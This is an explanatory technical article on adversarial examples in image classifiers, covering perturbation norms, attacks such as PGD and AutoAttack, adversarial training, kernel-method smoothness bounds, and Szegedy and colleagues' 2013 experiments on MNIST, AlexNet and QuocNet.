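# Adversarial examples in deep networks: why small perturbations flip predictions and how the smoothness assumption of kernel methods fails

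## Image classifiers, small perturbations and how robustness is measured

An adversarial example is an input to a machine-learning model, usually an image, altered by a small, deliberately chosen perturbation so that a model that was right about the original is wrong about the altered version. In the best-known case, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, added faint noise to a photograph of a panda, using a pattern computed from the image-recognition network GoogLeNet. The network's answer changed from "panda" at 57.7% confidence to "gibbon" at 99.3%, according to a caption in *Convolutional neural networks*, an overview for radiologists. The two pictures look the same to a person. The noise changed each pixel value by 0.007 on the network's internal scale, about the smallest step in an 8-bit image. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both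 Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) adds that an ordinary PNG file could not store a change that small.

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) had named such inputs "adversarial examples" a year earlier. It presented them as evidence that deep networks violate an assumption behind many kernel methods, that inputs close enough to a training example receive its label. Researchers still disagree about why. Any answer requires a measure of closeness and a way to tell whether a model has adversarial examples near a given image. Finding one is enough to show that it does, but showing that there are none is much harder, and researchers have often wrongly believed they had done so.

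### Images as vectors, classifiers as scores

A greyscale image is a list of brightness values, and a colour image is three such lists, one each for red, green and blue. These values, scaled to between 0 and 1, form a vector x. Most experiments on adversarial examples use one of three datasets. MNIST contains handwritten digits at 28 by 28 pixels, so each image is a vector of 784 numbers. CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs in ten categories, such as airplanes and cats, at 32 by 32 pixels, so each image has 3,072 numbers. ImageNet contains larger colour photographs in a thousand categories, and at the common size of 224 by 224 pixels, each image has 150,528 numbers.

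A classifier is a function F that turns this vector into one score per class, and its label for the image is the class with the highest score. (Percentages like those for the panda come from rescaling the scores so that they add up to one.) The margin at an image x with correct class y is the gap between the correct score and the best rival:

m(x) = F_y(x) − max F_j(x), the maximum running over all classes j other than y.

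A positive margin means the classifier labels the image correctly. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the two highest scores tie and the predicted label changes, so a perturbation that moves a correctly classified image to the boundary reduces its margin to zero.

Training lowers a quantity called the loss, which is large when the network gives the correct class a low probability. The input gradient is a vector that shows how the loss, or any of the scores, changes with each pixel value. Software that computes how to adjust a network's weights can also find the input gradient with about the same amount of computation, so anyone who has the weights can work out which pixel values to raise and which to lower to increase the loss.

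### How small is small?

A perturbation δ is also a vector, and its size depends on the norm. The ℓ∞ norm, ‖δ‖∞ = max |δ_i|, is the largest change to any one pixel value. The ℓ2 norm, ‖δ‖₂ = √(Σ δ_i²), is the Euclidean length of the whole change. The perturbation budget ε is the largest size allowed in the chosen norm. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public benchmark of robust models, set the budgets that most papers now use: 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm or 0.5 in the ℓ2 norm for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 in the ℓ∞ norm for ImageNet.

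Image files number brightness from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets each value move eight steps either way. A red value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128. That is about 3% of the range, but all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image can move at once. If every one of them moves by the full amount, the ℓ2 length of the change is

√3072 × 8/255 ≈ 55.4 × 0.0314 ≈ 1.74,

and no perturbation within the budget can be longer. For a 224 by 224 colour image the same sum at 4/255 gives about 6.09: half the change per pixel value, and three and a half times the length. In the other direction, an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image comes to only 2.3 brightness steps per value, though it would equally permit a single value to jump by half of the whole range.

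Using these budgets assumes that the perturbation doesn't change the true label, which is mostly correct. But in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) showed people CIFAR-10 images that an attack had altered within 8/255 to fool their best network. They estimated that roughly 10% of attacked images no longer fitted their original label. The human study was small, and the network had been trained to resist attack. Perturbations that defeat such networks are more likely to fool people too. The result therefore doesn't cast doubt on the panda example, but it does make 100% accuracy under attack an unreasonable target at this budget.

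Another complaint is that real attackers have no reason to stay within an ℓ∞ or ℓ2 limit. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) agree in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, but defend the norms by arguing that a model that fails under such a tight restriction will almost certainly fail under a looser, more realistic one.

### From margin to guarantee

A large margin protects an image only if the margin cannot fall quickly. The Lipschitz constant L of a function g is the largest ratio of change in output to change in input over all pairs of inputs, so that |g(x) − g(x′)| ≤ L‖x − x′‖ for every x and x′. Let g be the margin function for class y, and let its value at x be m, a positive number. Then for any perturbation δ,

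g(x + δ) ≥ g(x) − L‖δ‖ = m − L‖δ‖.

The right-hand side is positive whenever ‖δ‖ < m/L. The margin is then positive too, so class y keeps the highest score and the label does not change. With a margin of 2 and L = 10, the guaranteed radius m/L is 0.2. With L = 1,000, it is 0.002, which in the ℓ2 norm is smaller than a change of one brightness step in a single pixel value.

Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) call such a radius a certificate in *Lipschitz Thinking*. They state it for the case where L bounds the whole vector of scores instead of the margin. The radius is then smaller, because one perturbation can lower the winning score and raise a rival score at the same time. It becomes m/(√2·L) in the ℓ2 norm, which *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (2018) also gives, and m/(2L) in the ℓ∞ norm.

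The margin m and the constant L mean little on their own, because multiplying every score by ten multiplies both by ten without changing any label. A large L also does not prove that an adversarial example lies near any particular image, since L is a worst case over all pairs of inputs, including pairs that look nothing like a photograph. For a linear classifier with two classes, m/L is exactly the distance to the decision boundary, but for a deep network it can be far smaller than that distance. The usual estimate of L multiplies the constants of the separate layers, which takes little computation but makes m/L smaller still. Brau and colleagues add that a certificate guarantees that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct, so a network that is wrong at x stays wrong throughout the certified radius.

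### Searching for the perturbation

To show that a label really does flip, someone has to find the perturbation, and random noise is a poor way to look. Carlini and colleagues give the arithmetic for a system that fails once in a billion random trials: a million trials have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure. Attacks therefore follow the input gradient. The standard one is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the common yardstick. For an ℓ∞ budget it goes like this:

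1. Take a correctly classified image and add random noise of at most ε to each pixel value.
2. Compute the input gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move every pixel value by a fixed step α, upwards where its entry in the gradient is positive and downwards where it is negative, so that the loss rises.
4. Pull back any value that has strayed more than ε from the original, and clip everything to the range from 0 to 1. This is the projection.
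5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times, then start again from fresh noise. If any run produces a wrong label, the image counts as lost.

Steps 2 to 4 can be written as x^(t+1) = Π( x^t + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x^t, y)) ), where L is now the loss, θ the network's weights and Π the projection. (The method is called "descent" because it descends the negative of the loss.) *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) uses typical settings of 20 steps of size ε/4 and three restarts. For an ℓ2 budget, the step follows the gradient itself instead of its signs. The older fast gradient sign method, which produced the gibbon example, takes a single step of size ε with no random start.

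The loss has many local maxima within the allowed perturbations, and PGD can stop at a low one. Mądry and colleagues tested this by starting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images. The maxima they found were far apart but had nearly the same loss, with no outliers, and they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much higher ones. This has held up fairly well for their own networks. They reported 46% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, and a stronger set of attacks later lowered this to 44.04%. For some other networks, PGD has greatly overestimated robustness.

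### What a failed attack proves

Clean accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly without an attack. Robust accuracy is, ideally, the share that it classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Croce and colleagues note that computing this exactly is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, and in practice it is infeasible at scale. Papers instead report the share that survives the strongest attack tried. Images for which the attack finds an adversarial example are certainly not safe, but a better search might also find adversarial examples for some of the rest. The reported number is therefore an upper limit on the true one. Certificates such as m/L give a lower limit, and the two limits can be far apart.

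The upper limit is least reliable when the model's gradients are misleading. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) defines gradient masking as any effect of a defence, intended or not, that makes the model's gradients less useful to an attacker. Operations without a proper derivative and randomness at test time can both cause it. The adversarial examples still exist, but an attack that relies on gradients has more difficulty finding them.

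*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) shows that a gradient-based attack can fail because of the scale of a network's scores. The gradient of the usual loss shrinks as the network's confidence in the correct class approaches 100%, and eventually the computer rounds it to exactly zero. In one CIFAR-10 model with a published claim to robustness, nearly every entry of the gradient had vanished, so PGD had nothing to follow. Croce and Hein divided all the model's scores by a constant, which doesn't change its predictions, and the same attack then gave a much lower robust accuracy, so a flat loss at an image is not evidence that the decision boundary is far away.

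Some checks expose the problem. An attack with many steps should succeed more often than one with a single step, and an attack that uses gradients should succeed more often than one that does not. With no limit on the size of the perturbation, an attack should always succeed, since it could replace the picture with a picture of something else. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) applied such checks to published defences and found that PGD without this limit still failed to reduce the accuracy of one of them, Adversarial Interpolation, to 0%.

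To address this, Croce and Hein built AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images that the earlier attacks failed to get misclassified. The first two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, and one of them replaces the usual loss with one that doesn't change when the model's scores are rescaled. The third searches for the smallest perturbation that flips the label. The fourth, Square Attack, queries the model without using gradients. Croce and Hein retested over 50 models from 35 papers and measured a lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported in all but two cases. For 13 models, it was lower by more than ten percentage points.

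AutoAttack is itself an attack, so it gives only an upper limit on robust accuracy, and some of its figures have since come down. On the RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, one defence drops from 18.50% to 7.40% after more restarts of the attack. Another drops from 71.28% to 64.20% under perturbations made for the model it was based on. (Perturbations made for one model can fool another, an effect called transfer.) *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a survey of 186 robust models, gives the top CIFAR-10 entry as 75.28%, but the leaderboard has since cut that figure to 73.10%, which puts the model in second place. At the bottom of the leaderboard, an ordinary network has a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0.0%, which no stronger attack could lower.

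### Adversarial training

Nearly all the models high on that list come from adversarial training, that is, training on perturbed inputs chosen to raise the current model's loss. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a single formula:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where E is the average over images x and their labels y. The inner maximum is the attack: for each image, find the perturbation within the budget that hurts the present network most. The outer minimum is ordinary training, except that the weights adjust to the perturbed images. With ε = 0 the formula reduces to standard training. In practice each round runs PGD on a batch of images, updates the weights on the results and then attacks again, since the old perturbations no longer suit the new weights. With the customary ten steps of PGD, Bartoldson and colleagues put the cost of a round at nine times that of a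 normal one.

PGD finds only an approximate maximum, so adversarial training minimizes a lower bound on the worst-case loss, as Brau and colleagues point out. A network can have a low training loss and still have adversarial examples within the budget that PGD missed. Unlike a certificate, adversarial training gives no guarantee of robustness, and the only way to find out how well it has worked is to attack the trained network.

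## What kernel methods assume about smoothness

Adversarial training doesn't guarantee robustness because it doesn't limit how fast a network's output changes between the points tested in the attack. Kernel methods, which Szegedy and colleagues contrasted with deep networks, do have such a limit. Their training objective penalises the RKHS norm of the learned function. This norm and the distance over which inputs count as similar together cap the function's slope. Whether the cap is low enough to be useful depends on the data.

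### A weighted sum of similarities

A kernel K(x, x′) is a function that takes two inputs and returns a number for how similar they are. A kernel machine compares a new input x with each training example x₁, …, xₙ and adds up the similarities, each with its own weight:

f(x) = Σ αᵢ K(x, xᵢ).

Training chooses the weights αᵢ. With two classes labelled +1 and −1, the predicted label is the sign of f(x). With more classes, each class has its own weights and score. Support vector machines, the best-known kernel method, have this form, usually with a constant added.

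The two kernels that matter most here are the Gaussian and the Laplacian:

Gaussian: K(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2σ²)

Laplacian: K(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖ / σ)

The Gaussian and Laplacian kernels both use the Euclidean distance. Both equal 1 when the inputs are identical and fall towards 0 as the inputs move apart, at a rate set by the length scale σ. At distance σ the Gaussian similarity is 0.61 and the Laplacian 0.37; at 3σ they are 0.01 and 0.05. (Some definitions omit the 2 in the Gaussian's exponent, which only rescales σ.) The shapes differ most near zero distance, where the Gaussian has a rounded top and the Laplacian a sharp point.

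The Laplacian and Gaussian kernels both belong to the Matérn family, which has a smoothness parameter ν in addition to the scale σ. *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues, 2025) gives the formulas. The kernel is the Laplacian at ν = 1/2, equals (1 + √3r/σ)·exp(−√3r/σ) at distance r when ν = 3/2, and becomes the Gaussian as ν goes to infinity. The choice of kernel therefore determines how smooth the learned function will be.

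A kernel also has to be symmetric and positive definite, meaning that Σ cᵢcⱼK(xᵢ, xⱼ), summed over all pairs, is never negative, whatever the points xᵢ and the numbers cᵢ. This condition ensures that some map φ turns each input into a vector, possibly with infinitely many entries, such that K(x, x′) is the inner product ⟨φ(x), φ(x′)⟩. The slope limit follows from this representation.

### What training trades away

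The functions that a kernel can build, as weighted sums or as limits of such sums, form its reproducing kernel Hilbert space, or RKHS. Each has a norm, which for a weighted sum is

‖f‖² = Σ αᵢ αⱼ K(xᵢ, xⱼ), over all pairs i and j.

The norm must be large when the function takes very different values at inputs the kernel treats as similar. For Matérn kernels, *Unified Native Spaces in Kernel Methods* (2025) matches the norm to a Sobolev norm of order ν + d/2, where d is the number of input dimensions. A Sobolev norm measures the size of a function together with its derivatives up to the given order, so a larger ν penalises more derivatives.

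Kernel ridge regression, the simplest way to train such a model, looks for the function that minimises

(1/n) Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))² + λ‖f‖².

The first term measures how poorly the function fits the labels, and the second penalizes its norm with weight λ. This penalty limits the norm, which *Exploring Adversarial Examples for Efficient Active Learning in Machine Learning Classifiers* (2021) shows by comparing the trained function with the function that is zero everywhere. With labels of ±1, the zero function has an average squared error of 1 and a norm of 0, so its total is 1. Training minimizes the total, so the trained function's total is at most 1. Therefore λ‖f‖² ≤ 1 and ‖f‖ ≤ 1/√λ. With λ = 0.01, the norm is at most 10.

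As λ shrinks to zero, the ceiling disappears and the model becomes the smallest-norm function in the RKHS that fits every label exactly. Its weights are α = K⁻¹y, where K is now the matrix of similarities between training examples and y is the vector of labels. Its squared norm is yᵀK⁻¹y.

### From the norm to a slope

The RKHS has a property that gives it its name: the value of f at any input is an inner product, f(x) = ⟨f, φ(x)⟩. The difference between two values is then

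f(x) − f(x′) = ⟨f, φ(x) − φ(x′)⟩.

An inner product is never larger than the product of the two lengths (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality), so

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ‖f‖ · ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖.

Fiedler (2023), in *Lipschitz and Hölder continuity in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, treats this result as folklore. It says that the norm is a Lipschitz constant, though only if one measures the distance between inputs after φ has mapped them. To get back to pixels, expand the square:

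‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖² = K(x, x) + K(x′, x′) − 2K(x, x′) = 2 − 2K(x, x′).

For the Gaussian kernel this equals 2 − 2exp(−r²/2σ²), with r = ‖x − x′‖. Since 1 − e^(−t) is never more than t, the whole expression is at most r²/σ², and therefore

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ‖f‖ · ‖x − x′‖ / σ.

So ‖f‖/σ bounds the Lipschitz constant in the ℓ2 norm, which gives a guaranteed radius, as it did for margins. If f fits the label ±1 exactly at a training example, every input closer than σ/‖f‖ receives the same label, so the smoothness assumption provably holds within that radius. To compare an ℓ∞ budget with this radius, one has to use the ℓ2 length of the longest perturbation the budget allows, which is 1.74 for 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

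The Laplacian kernel gives less. There the squared distance is 2 − 2exp(−r/σ), which is at most 2r/σ, so

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ‖f‖ · √(2‖x − x′‖ / σ).

A perturbation a hundred times smaller lowers the Gaussian limit a hundredfold but the Laplacian limit only tenfold. A tighter proof could not remove the square root, because for any two inputs x and x′, the function φ(x) − φ(x′) is in the RKHS and its values at those inputs differ by exactly as much as the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality allows. Fiedler concludes more generally that a Lipschitz kernel does not directly produce Lipschitz functions. A Laplacian kernel machine with finitely many terms does have a finite Lipschitz constant, at most Σ|αᵢ|/σ, but its RKHS norm alone does not bound this constant.

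A function needs a Sobolev order above d/2 to be continuous, so only the excess, ν, contributes to smoothness at a point. For the Laplacian kernel, ν = 1/2, which explains the square root. By ν = 3/2 the square root is gone, and the same steps bound the slope by √3·‖f‖/σ.

Charging for the norm is closely related to adversarial training. Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues (2025), in *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features*, let the attacker move φ(x) directly, by any vector of length up to δ, instead of changing pixels. The attacker's best move is to push along the direction of f, and the worst squared error comes out as

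(|y − f(x)| + δ‖f‖)².

Unlike PGD, this calculation needs no search. With a Gaussian kernel, a pixel perturbation of ℓ2 norm at most ε moves φ(x) by at most ε/σ, so setting δ = ε/σ covers every allowed perturbation. It also covers many feature vectors that don't correspond to any image, so the result overestimates the worst case.

Adversarial training on actual inputs does not replace the penalty. Zhang and Li (2023), in *Understanding Overfitting in Adversarial Training via Kernel Regression*, show that without suitable regularisation it can give a kernel machine a larger Lipschitz constant and a larger error on new data than ordinary kernel regression. With a well-chosen λ, both can be smaller. The larger Lipschitz constant could arise because a function forced to stay level around each training point has to rise and fall more steeply between those points.

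### Two points, then three

Take two training points at distance 1, with labels +1 and −1, and fit them exactly with a Gaussian kernel. Let k be the kernel value between them. The weights are 1/(1 − k) and −1/(1 − k), and the squared norm is

‖f‖² = 2/(1 − k).

The closer k is to 1, the more alike the points look to the kernel, and the larger the norm needed to tell them apart. The results for three length scales are:

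| σ | k | Norm ‖f‖ | Slope limit ‖f‖/σ | Steepest actual slope | Guaranteed radius σ/‖f‖ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.135 | 1.52 | 3.04 | 2.81 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.607 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.24 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.946 | 6.08 | 2.03 | 2.03 | 0.49 |

The last function is the smoothest even though it has the largest norm. Its norm is four times that of the first, but its σ is six times as large, and the slope depends on the ratio of the two. No function could have a much smaller maximum slope, since any function that falls from +1 to −1 over a distance of 1 has a slope of at least 2 somewhere. The decision boundary lies halfway, at 0.5, so the guaranteed radius at σ = 3 is nearly the full distance to it. For a Laplacian kernel with the same σ, the norm is only 2.66, but because of the square root the guaranteed radius is about 0.21. This machine's predictions are no easier to flip here, since the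 boundary is in the same place.

With more terms, the limit can be far looser. In *Generalised Lipschitz Regularisation Equals Distributional Robustness*, Cranko, Shi and colleagues (2020) sampled 100 Gaussian kernel machines with random weights on MNIST images and warned that the limit from the norm can be loose. A kernel machine with a large ‖f‖/σ is therefore not necessarily steep.

If we add a third point, so that the points lie at 0, 1 and 2 on a line, and label all three +1, the norm with σ = 3 is 1.24 and the slope limit is 0.41. If an annotation error changes the middle label to −1, the norm jumps to 26.2 and the slope limit to 8.7. With σ = 1, the same change raises both the norm and the slope limit only from 1.33 to 3.73. The longer length scale helped with two points but hurts here, because the three points are nearly identical under the kernel, yet the function must take a different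 value at the middle one. Whatever σ is, every function that fits two points 0.1 apart with opposite labels must have a slope of at least 20 somewhere between them.

Real datasets contain wrong and ambiguous labels, so this matters in practice. Belkin, Ma and Mandal (2018), in *To Understand Deep Learning We Need to Understand Kernel Learning*, proved that if the labels are noisy, then with high probability any function in the Gaussian RKHS that fits n examples in d dimensions with some fixed margin has a norm above

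A · exp(B · n^(1/d)),

for some positive constants A and B. They describe this as nearly exponential growth with the amount of data. In few dimensions it is. But for MNIST, with d = 784, n^(1/d) only creeps from 1.009 to 1.014 as n goes from 1,000 to 60,000, so the formula by itself predicts almost no growth for images.

Their experiments are better evidence. On 50-dimensional synthetic data with two cleanly separated classes, 1% label noise raised the norm of the fitted function more than tenfold. On MNIST, 1% noise also raised it significantly. On TIMIT, a speech dataset whose labels are already uncertain, even 10% extra noise made little difference. In all these experiments, accuracy on ordinary test data fell only by roughly the amount of noise added. A kernel machine can therefore lose nearly all of its slope guarantee without the loss being visible in its clean accuracy.

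A Laplacian kernel fits random labels in far fewer passes through the data than a Gaussian kernel. When Belkin and colleagues trained both on MNIST images, the Gaussian kernel needed 20 passes to fit all the real labels and 873 to fit random ones, while the Laplacian kernel needed 4 and 7. In this respect the Laplacian kernel looks more like a deep network than like the Gaussian kernel, since, as they note, neural networks with the common ReLU unit also fit random labels easily. The ReLU outputs max(0, z) for an input z, so it has a kink, as the Laplacian kernel does.

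A positive λ reduces this problem because the model no longer has to fit every label exactly. Kernel methods therefore assume smoothness, but how smooth the fitted function is depends on λ, σ and the data. Experiments are needed to determine whether trained kernel machines withstand attacks.

### Why deep learning wanted more than smoothness

The researchers who moved from kernels to deep networks thought the smoothness assumption was too little to learn from, not that it was false. In *The Curse of Highly Variable Functions for Local Kernel Machines* (2005), Bengio, Delalleau and Le Roux argued against methods that rely on smoothness alone. A Gaussian kernel is local, meaning that the prediction f(x) depends mostly on the training examples near x. If the right answer changes many times across the input space, the model needs examples near each change.

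Standard kernel regression suffers from the curse of dimensionality. If reaching a given error takes n examples in one dimension, it takes on the order of n^((4+d)/5) in d dimensions. For example, 100 examples in one dimension become about 400,000 in ten, and in the 784 dimensions of MNIST the number has 316 digits. Bengio and colleagues note that if the data lie on a smooth surface of lower dimension, the number of examples depends on the dimension of that surface instead. Photographs fill very little of the space of possible pixel values, so the raw pixel count exaggerates the problem.

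Their main argument is based on the number of variations rather than the number of dimensions. Along any straight line, a Gaussian kernel machine with k terms can cross zero at most 2k times. If the correct decision boundary crosses some line 2k times, the machine needs at least k training examples, even if the crossings follow a regular pattern. For example, a sine wave has a short formula, but a local learner needs examples from every cycle it has to learn and has no information about the wave beyond them.

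A second result concerns parity, the function that returns +1 if a string of d bits contains an even number of ones and −1 otherwise. Changing any one bit changes the answer, so every string's nearest neighbours all have the opposite label. Bengio and colleagues proved that a machine made of Gaussians of equal width, centred on the bit strings themselves, needs at least 2^(d−1) of them to compute parity. For 20 bits that is 524,288, half of all possible strings. They also report that d + 1 Gaussians, or 21 for 20 bits, are enough if the centres can lie anywhere. The exponential requirement therefore comes from tying the centres to the training examples, as the standard kernel machine does.

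Parity is a toy example of a function that assuming smoothness doesn't help a model learn. Object recognition is very different at the scale of single pixels, where changing one value almost never changes the label. According to *Representation Learning* (2012), a review of the field, local kernel machines need examples to "map out the wrinkles of the target function". The review recommends learners that don't rely exclusively on smoothness, but adds that a kernel machine can still be useful on top of a representation a network has learned.

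The argument applies only to local kernels. *Additive Gaussian Processes* (2011) builds kernels by summing terms that each compare only a few of the input values. Two distant inputs can then influence each other if they agree on some of those values, so the model can extrapolate where a Gaussian kernel can't. *Locality defeats the curse of dimensionality in convolutional teacher-student scenarios* (2021) notes that error in practice falls much faster than the worst-case rate of P^(−1/d) for P examples in d dimensions. It suggests this may be because the function to be learned combines functions of small image patches, which a kernel built from patches can exploit.

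Depth alone doesn't overcome the curse of dimensionality either. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) considers targets generated by very wide, randomly initialised convolutional networks with several layers. If such a target depends on the whole input, no method can make the error fall faster than P^(−3/d), where d is now the effective dimension of the target. Bengio and colleagues were right that smoothness alone is too weak an assumption for complicated targets, but a deep model escapes the curse only when the task has structure it can use.

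### The premise about nearby inputs

Szegedy and colleagues describe the hope that deep networks would generalise to regions far from any training example. Two photographs of one object from different viewpoints can have very different pixel values, so a local kernel gives them little similarity, even though they share a label and much of their statistical structure. Many stacked nonlinear layers were supposed to capture that shared structure and label the second photograph correctly even if no training image was close to it in pixel values.

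The argument concerned only inputs far from the training examples. Szegedy and colleagues noticed that it assumed generalisation close to those examples "works as expected", meaning that the network gives the correct class a high probability within some small radius of each training image. This seemed reasonable, since a model that can recognise a car from a new angle should also recognise the same photograph after an invisible change to its pixel values.

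The smoothness assumption combines two claims that kernel methods link by design. The first is that tiny changes to a picture normally leave the object in it the same, which Szegedy and colleagues accept for computer vision. The second is that a trained model's output changes little when the picture changes little. In a Gaussian kernel machine, the penalty on ‖f‖ ensures this to the extent that the norm stays small. An ordinary network's training loss depends on its outputs at the training images, and the usual extra penalty, on the size of the weights, restrains the slope between those images only indirectly. Whether the second claim held for networks was therefore an empirical question, but until 2013 it was treated as too obvious to check.

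## The 2013 experiments on image classifiers

Szegedy and colleagues tested the smoothness assumption by searching, one image at a time, for the smallest change that would make a trained network give a wrong answer. They found a hard-to-see change for every network they studied and every image they tried, and concluded that the assumption does not hold for deep networks. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, a theoretical paper from 2026, credits them with first observing the phenomenon, although other researchers had already attacked support vector machines in a similar way.

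### Three sizes of network

The smallest models classified MNIST digits. Three were linear classifiers, in which each class score is a weighted sum of the 784 pixel values. They differed in weight decay, a penalty on the size of the weights. Two were networks with ten outputs and two hidden layers of 100 or 200 units each (100-100-10 and 200-200-10). The sixth put a linear classifier on top of 400 features from an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input.

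AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet competition, has five convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, and three fully connected layers. QuocNet was larger, with about a billion weights. It had learned its features from about ten million unlabeled YouTube images, and Szegedy and colleagues trained a classifier on those features to distinguish cars from everything else.

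### Searching for the smallest perturbation

For an image x and a wrong class t, the goal is to find the perturbation r with the smallest ℓ2 length such that the network labels x + r as t and every pixel value stays between 0 and 1. Gradient methods can't use the label directly, because it stays the same until it suddenly jumps. The search therefore replaces it with the loss for class t, which falls gradually as the network gives t more probability, and minimises

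‖r‖ + C · loss(x + r, t).

If C is too small, the length dominates, r shrinks to zero and the label stays correct. If C is too large, the label changes but r is longer than it needs to be. The best C is the smallest one that still changes the label. (Szegedy and colleagues put the weight on the length instead of the loss, and also asked for the smallest weight, which is backwards in that form. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, restate the goal as the weight that gives the shortest successful perturbation.)

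Tabacof and Valle (2015), in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, wrote the search out as an algorithm:

1. Take a correctly classified image, pick a wrong class t and hold the network's weights fixed.
2. Start with a tiny C and minimise the expression above. If the network does not answer t, double C and try again until it does.
3. The best C now lies between 0, which always fails, and the value that worked. Try the midpoint, starting from the last perturbation found.
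4. If the midpoint works, keep its perturbation and make it the new upper end. Otherwise make it the new lower end.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the two ends nearly meet, then return the last perturbation that worked.

The minimiser in steps 2 and 3 is box-constrained L-BFGS. It uses recent gradients to estimate how the slope is changing, which lets it take better steps than plain gradient descent. The box constraint keeps the pixel values in range. Methods like L-BFGS require too much computation to train large networks, but here the only unknowns are the pixel values, which are far fewer than the weights.

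The 2013 search fixes a wrong label and looks for the smallest perturbation that produces it, whereas PGD searches within a fixed perturbation budget. The 2013 search therefore gives a separate distance to misclassification for each image. This distance is an upper bound, because a network's loss has many local minima and the search may miss a shorter perturbation.

The 2013 search seems to have found perturbations only slightly larger than necessary. In *DeepFool*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) compared it with their own search, which repeatedly steps to the nearest decision boundary of a linear approximation to the network. On a fully connected MNIST network, the 2013 search needed perturbations averaging 12% of the image's Euclidean norm, and DeepFool needed 11%. On a small CIFAR-10 network, the figures were 3.9% and 3.0%. The 2013 search therefore made networks look slightly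 more robust than they were. It was also slower, taking more than two seconds per digit, compared with 50 milliseconds for DeepFool.

### How far the images had to move

Szegedy and colleagues reported distortion as the root-mean-square change per pixel value, √(Σ rᵢ² / n), which is the ℓ2 length of the perturbation divided by √n. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so √n is 28.

The 100-100-10 network had made no errors on its training images and had a test error of 1.64%. Perturbations averaging 0.058 per pixel, an ℓ2 length of about 1.6 (0.058 × 28), reduced its accuracy on those training images to 0%. The same reduction took an average of 0.065 per pixel for the 200-200-10 network and 0.086 for the autoencoder model. Altering training images tests the smoothness assumption directly because the assumption is about inputs close to training examples.

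Random noise caused far fewer errors, even when it was much larger. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 has a length of about 8.4, five times that of the adversarial perturbations, yet the 100-100-10 network misclassified only 5% of the noisy images. The noise is spread over all 784 dimensions, so it typically moves an image by only about 0.3 along any particular direction, while the adversarial perturbation moves it the full 1.6 in a direction that changes the prediction.

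A change of 0.058 is about 15 brightness steps out of 255, which is visible on a digit to anyone looking for it, though the digit stays easy to read. "Hardly perceptible" describes the AlexNet result better, since the average distortion over 64 images was 0.0065, or about 1.7 brightness steps. The ℓ2 length of that distortion, about 2.5, is larger than for MNIST only because the photographs have almost 200 times as many pixel values. The paper shows several of these photographs, all of which AlexNet labelled "ostrich" after the change, and states that the examples were chosen at random. For QuocNet, it shows pictures of cars that the classifier no longer recognised, but gives no average distortion.

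### Perturbations that fool other networks

A perturbation found by following one network's gradients might exploit a quirk of that network alone. To test this, Szegedy and colleagues gave each MNIST model the images they had altered to fool the others. The percentages below are the errors each model made. (The linear model with intermediate weight decay is left out.)

| Perturbation made for | Average distortion | Linear, weak decay | Linear, strong decay | 100-100-10 | 200-200-10 | Autoencoder |
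|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, weak decay | 0.062 | 100% | 22.7% | 2% | 3.9% | 2.7% |
| Linear, strong decay | 0.14 | 71.9% | 100% | 48.1% | 47% | 34.4% |
| 100-100-10 | 0.058 | 28.9% | 21.1% | 100% | 6.6% | 2% |
| 200-200-10 | 0.065 | 38.2% | 23.8% | 20.3% | 100% | 2.7% |
| Autoencoder | 0.086 | 23.4% | 24.8% | 9.4% | 6.6% | 100% |
| Gaussian noise | 0.1 | 5.0% | 18.3% | 0% | 0% | 0.8% |
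| Gaussian noise | 0.3 | 15.6% | 22.7% | 5% | 4.3% | 3.1% |

Szegedy and colleagues described the share that transferred as relatively large, which is generous for some of these pairs. The 200-200-10 network misclassified only 6.6% of the images altered to cause errors in the 100-100-10 network. The 21.1% for the linear model with strong decay isn't evidence of transfer, since that model already misclassified 21.2% of the unaltered training images. The perturbations that transferred best to the deeper networks were more than twice as large as most of the others. Still, noise with a distortion of 0.1 caused no errors in either two-layer network, so even 6.6% from a much smaller perturbation is a real effect.

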